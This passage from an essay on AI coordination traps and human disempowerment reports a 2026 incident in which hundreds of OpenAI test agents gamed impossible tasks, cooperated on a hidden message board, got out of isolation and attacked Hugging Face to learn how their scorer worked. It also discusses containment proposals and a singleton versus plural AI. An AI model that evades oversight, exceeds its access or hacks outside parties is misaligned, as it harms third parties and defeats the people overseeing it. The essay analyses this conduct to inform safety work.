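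Following Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues would attribute a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict its behaviour. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, even though describing any single bot as having goals might not be useful. They admit that this is quite speculative because emergent goals are hard to identify even in theory, and some of their examples come from animals and simpler AI systems.

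### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it had intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

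Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all this without improving their scores.

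Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

The board had some features of a group agent. Agents divided the work, and one handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

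Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters sought out agents that had little time left or thought their own score was already lost, and sometimes put heavy pressure on them, which weakens this evidence for a collective goal. Still, OpenAI found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were looking for whatever might be useful to the "swarm".

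The swarm was far from unified. Agents disrupted each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some read the board, judged the attack wrong and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. One formal test of agency is whether the board, treated as a single agent, would have called off the attack if it had learned that the scorer made no check. It might well have, but each agent would also have had its own reason to stop, so attributing a goal to the board would add little to the explanation.

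Training had rewarded several parts of the behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which agents were rewarded during training for cheating or tampering with their surroundings. In rare cases, agents also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced that too. OpenAI thinks this began when models that had learned to cooperate through an approved tool tried to cooperate in settings where they didn't have it. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

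OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board by rebuilding the system the agents were using, without realising the board's importance. A new board appeared within days. In that respect the board resembles the gasoline line and Andrew Critch's other robust agent-agnostic processes, but it returned because of a tendency that training had put into every copy of the model. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise its systems in this test when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get.

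The incident is therefore stronger evidence of flawed training than of a goal that emerged from the group. Working as a group mostly made the agents more capable. METR thinks they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, partly because some experiments required one agent to give up its own chances.

### General ability across a network

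Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a broader version of this point seven months earlier in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI on its own. Safety research mostly assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system.

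Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A fourth hands out the work and combines the results. None of them could produce the report alone. They expect such networks to spread because the most powerful models are too expensive for most jobs and companies will prefer cheaper specialists. Common standards that let agents find and hire each other would speed this up. People might also do narrow jobs for a network that sets its own objectives.

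They also think groups of AI agents could form group agents in Christian List's sense, with beliefs and goals that differ from their members'. They offer less support for this than for the growth of shared abilities. A network that can produce a report none of its members could write alone may still have no goal beyond what its user asked for.

Agents' abilities also don't simply add up when they work together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact, if there is enough computing power. But the larger teams in *Worse Together* did less than the smaller ones, and the agents on the message board never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. Single models have also become much more capable since 2025, so the best of them depend less on other agents.

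A patchwork might be hard to notice because it could develop gradually and nobody would be testing it as one system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. OpenAI's experience supports their concern. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

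Their main proposal is to let agents trade only inside controlled markets, cut off from the open internet, with people checking anything that could affect the outside world. They don't expect any single barrier to be enough, so they also propose monitoring, safety training for each agent and regulation. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet in July, but they got out by combining several previously unknown flaws.

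The members of an AI group may be copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but it is an advantage only if the model is sound. Among 700 people hired by a company, characters differ, and some of them will probably object to a crime. Most of the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model, so the same faults in training affected hundreds of them.

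## Whether people can stop a harmful process in time, and at what price

A company can shut down a thousand AI agents that run on its own computers. Stopping a harmful process in a whole economy is harder, because many people have to notice it, agree that it is harmful and act together. They don't have to do this immediately to avoid permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

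Opposition therefore has to grow before people lose the means to oppose. Suppose machines do 10 percent of a country's essential work, their share rises by 10 points a year, and people could manage without them until the share reaches 60 percent. Opponents then have five years to act. If they need three years to win an election, one to pass a law and two to enforce it, they are a year too late. If the machines' share rises by only 5 points a year, the opponents have four years to spare.

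### The feedbacks that gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the best-known scenarios of slow disempowerment are implausible because hardly anyone in them fights back. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Both rely on feedback, but he finds only feedback that makes things worse and none that limits the harm.

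One missing feedback is that people respond to what they believe is happening. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to. Expecting an outcome can also prevent it. If enough people expect AI to take away their power, they may stop its development before that happens. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about AI become strong enough to change its course.

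He also expects people to organise. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find organising easier than earlier workers did. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it. He also doubts that people would lose influence in the same way everywhere, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

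Some of these forces could speed the process up instead. Jedlička himself expects people whose incomes depend on AI companies to form a bloc that defends them, and children who grow up with affectionate machines may take the machines' side. Conflict between countries has often led governments to spend more on dangerous technology. A conflict has no set outcome, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias, since having escaped earlier traps doesn't mean societies will escape this one.

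His historical examples had mixed results. When the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 did better. Courts transported nearly 500 of them to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Farm labour was so cheap that the machines saved farmers little, so farmers had much less to lose by giving them up than mill owners did.

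### Why resistance might stop working

Jedlička's charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss revolt. They argue that revolt would lose its effectiveness, because an automated state would need few workers or soldiers and might predict unrest and stop it early. They also think it is risky to rely on the economy, culture or the state to rescue the other two, because pressure on any one of them spreads to the others.

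David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that people without jobs would have only activism left. He thinks a government can tolerate protesters who block roads as long as most people have to be at work in the morning. If 30 or 40 percent of the population could protest all day, he thinks the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse. Mobilisation, which Jedlička sees as a brake, would then lead to the loss of political power.

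Duvenaud also expects a long comfortable period in which services are cheap and most people have little reason to revolt. People would start competing with machines for land or energy only after the economy had doubled many times. Politicians would promise to protect jobs but would find no workable way to slow automation.

Experts may also be slow to react. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* describes a shell game in which each specialist assumes the problem will be solved in a field they know less about. An economist might expect voters to deal with it, while a political scientist might expect the market to.

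The history of protest movements supports Duvenaud's explanation of why resistance works. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupying powers. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones, and campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides. In Belarus in 2020, huge crowds protested after Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won an election, but the security forces stayed loyal and he kept power. Protests could fail this way more often if soldiers and police were replaced by machines that never changed sides.

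But governments and companies still need people. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios had no other good source of scripts. The same strike might fail in ten years, so Jedlička and Duvenaud could both be right about resistance, at different times. The danger in Duvenaud's story is that people would be most comfortable while a strike could still help them.

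### Villages that kept their pastures

Garrett Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture because each gains by adding another animal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for real communities in the same position and found many that had avoided ruin, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, which adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting cows. The official who imposed the fines kept half of each one, so he had a good reason to look for offenders.

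At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers used to fight over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they began to list the places and draw lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good places. A fisher whose turn had come would arrive at dawn and chase off anyone who had taken the spot. The fishers enforced the system themselves with almost no effort or expense.

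Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had much in common. It was clear who could use the resource. The users helped to write the rules, and governments had to let them organise. The users, or people who answered to them, watched for cheating, and a first offence usually brought only a small penalty. Light penalties would also suit the fish farmers on Scott Alexander's lake, whose filters may break down by accident. Other Turkish fisheries failed, including one at Bodrum, where new boats kept arriving. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's principles.

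These cases refute the idea that people will inevitably destroy what they share unless a ruler or a private owner takes over, but they are less encouraging about the whole planet. Ostrom's groups had between 50 and 15,000 members, each within a single country. In 1999, she and several colleagues listed reasons why global problems would be harder, including that no one can force a country to join an agreement and that people have only one planet on which to learn from their mistakes. They also warned that change was getting faster. Törbel, by contrast, had centuries to adjust its rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

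### Why the ozone treaty worked faster than the climate treaties

Governments have twice tried to stop the whole world from releasing a harmful gas, with very different results.

| | CFCs and similar gases | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Main treaties | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997), Paris Agreement (2015) |
| Who has to change | A few dozen chemical producers, and makers of products such as refrigerators, foams and sprays | Almost everyone who runs a power station, factory, vehicle or boiler |
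| Substitutes | Available within a few years at modest cost | Expensive until the 2010s, now cheap for electricity but not for steel, cement or flying |
| Penalty for staying out | Members restrict trade in the gases with non-members | None under the Paris Agreement |
| Result | Use down by about 99% | A projected record of 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, about two-thirds more than in 1990 |

The number of actors explains part of the difference. One company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it supported a treaty once it expected to sell the replacements. Carbon emissions come from many more sources, but China, the United States, India and the European Union produce about 60 percent of them, so four governments could make most of the cuts if they could persuade their own citizens and companies.

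The cost of substitutes matters more. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares official American estimates from the 1980s of the costs and benefits of controlling CFCs. The cost to the United States would be about $21 billion. Its benefits, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. Estimates that run more than a century ahead are rough, but benefits about 65 times the cost leave plenty of room for error. In the lake example, an owner pays $300 for a filter and saves himself only $1. By these estimates, the United States was hardly in such a trap over ozone, because it stood to gain even from acting alone.

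Carbon is much more like the lake. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and a tenth of that falls on the country that emits it. Acting alone, the country benefits only from cuts that cost less than $20 a tonne. Cheaper substitutes make more cuts worthwhile without any treaty, which is largely why solar power has spread so fast. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of about 2.8°C this century under current policies, down from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. That is progress, but much too slow to meet the agreement's goals.

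Verification does not by itself ensure that countries keep environmental commitments. Governments know roughly how much coal, oil and gas each country burns, yet countries still miss their climate targets. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 without penalty. But verification did help to protect the ozone layer. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

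### The race to build AI in 2026

Leaders of AI companies can see the trap they are in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain, and called this "the trap".

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It argued in its new policy that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Alexander's fish farmers reason the same way when they unplug their filters after Mike refuses to sign. People can understand this kind of trap and still be caught in it, and understanding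 it can make holding out alone look pointless.

Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic began calling for a way for leading developers and governments to slow down or pause together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to slow down now. He wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Under his plan, as described in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's. The US government might exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards, which would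 remove an obstacle in Andrew Critch's story about company boards. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic promised to let the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the call for a slowdown.

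Such agreement fits two situations. Each company may most want everyone to slow down, and keep racing only because it can't trust the others to do so. In that case, inspectors who could confirm that everyone had slowed might be enough. Or each company may most want its rivals to slow down while it carries on, in which case the companies also need a penalty, as the fish farmers do. A chief executive in either situation would call for a general slowdown, so their statements don't show which one the companies are in. Letting evaluators in is useful, but it isn't strong evidence either, because it harms a company far less than falling behind would.

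Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would benefit the leader most. Amodei may be sincere, but Ostrom's findings suggest that rivals and the public are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

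Governments were much less willing than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto argues that two American companies dominate the most advanced work. A deal between them might slow progress for a while, but neither government wants to give the other time to catch up or get further ahead.

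OpenAI has shown that a company can briefly pause AI training on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed once it could train those models without live internet access. In both cases OpenAI was repairing its own safeguards, which it had its own reasons to do. Eleven days is also a small part of a race that may last for years. The pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically possible, but only weak evidence that a company would give up its lead.

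In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A country that isn't leading in AI has less to lose from restraint, so it can propose rules without seeming to protect its own companies' advantage. But the topics announced so far don't include a limit on the pace of development, and Britain can't impose one on the United States or China.

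Amodei still hopes that competition can be made to help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes Amodei's account of a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He adds that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Recruits can reward a company for good safeguards, but they may be less keen to join one that has fallen behind.

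Advanced AI has few producers, which makes it easier to control, but unlike CFCs it has no cheap substitute, so a company that slows down gives up the product its customers most want. Compliance is also harder to verify. Outsiders can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers, so Amodei's evaluators would need to work inside the companies.

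These events give Jedlička some support. The calls for a slowdown respond to machines that people expect as well as those they already have, and they reached presidents within months of appearing in blog posts. So far, though, the calls have changed what the participants say much more than how fast they proceed.

### One gardener or many

Alexander's own remedy is far more ambitious than a treaty. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he says the only way to keep competition from eroding everything people value is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe. The Gardener would be a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough that no competitor could gain by abandoning them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a single power of this kind a singleton. Alexander chose the Gardener even though he knew that central control risks another Stalin, and he described the choice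 between control and competition as a really hard problem.

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about where this ambition leads. He takes the danger from AI seriously but thinks we should first ask how much of a disadvantage goodness is in a competition, and how well very intelligent agents would cooperate without a ruler. Mowshowitz's list of traps that never closed is a reason to ask the same questions.

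Carlsmith's deeper worry is that the plan closely resembles what it is meant to prevent. People have good reasons to distrust anyone who seeks unlimited power, including those who mean well. They learned this from dictators, and they built individual rights and checks and balances in response. Someone who sees the world only as a contest for power between agents with different values can easily forget why those protections exist. On that view, an AI that seizes everything has done nothing unusual, and we can object only to its values.

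Carlsmith makes a similar point about less complete forms of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested that someone may need to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he doesn't recommend, is to destroy all the specialised chips that AI runs on. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should ever take such a risk.

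A singleton would also make mistakes very hard to correct. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, notes that it could redistribute everything in the world as it liked, so the outcome would depend entirely on the values its makers gave it at the start. By contrast, a fisher at Alanya who thinks the rota is unfair can argue for a new one next September.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam wants many competing AIs instead. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) says concentrated power is the greatest risk. His family had lived under a dictatorship in Egypt that routinely lied to its citizens. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control fully in 1501 because it could spread harmful ideas. Naam expects defenders to be safer if they all have powerful AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He would also have each company's AI check the other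 companies' AIs.

The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports this last idea, because models from different companies might have been more likely to object than copies of one model. But independent systems don't always check each other. In the pricing experiments, rival sellers' software kept prices high.

Naam admits that attacks on software will probably get worse before defenders catch up, but argues in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* that plural societies have the better record, and that anyone who thinks AI is an exception must supply very strong evidence. A reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make the world safer. Alexander also expects the traps to form in competition between many AIs. Naam's plan protects people much better against a tyrant than against a race that nobody controls.

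Beren describes an oligopoly, a middle option between one AI and millions, in which a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. A few owners could reach an agreement more easily than millions, though they could also agree to exploit everyone else. Governments can also share authority over one activity and leave the rest alone. The Montreal Protocol restricts certain gases without a world government. Enforcing a fine on the lake requires an inspector who can find polluters, but the inspector doesn't have to run the farms.

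AI inspectors would need more power than that, because they would have to see inside the world's most valuable companies and be able to stop their work. How much power is worth granting them depends on how dangerous one AI could be. Naam said that to change his mind about plural AI, he would need to believe that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself.
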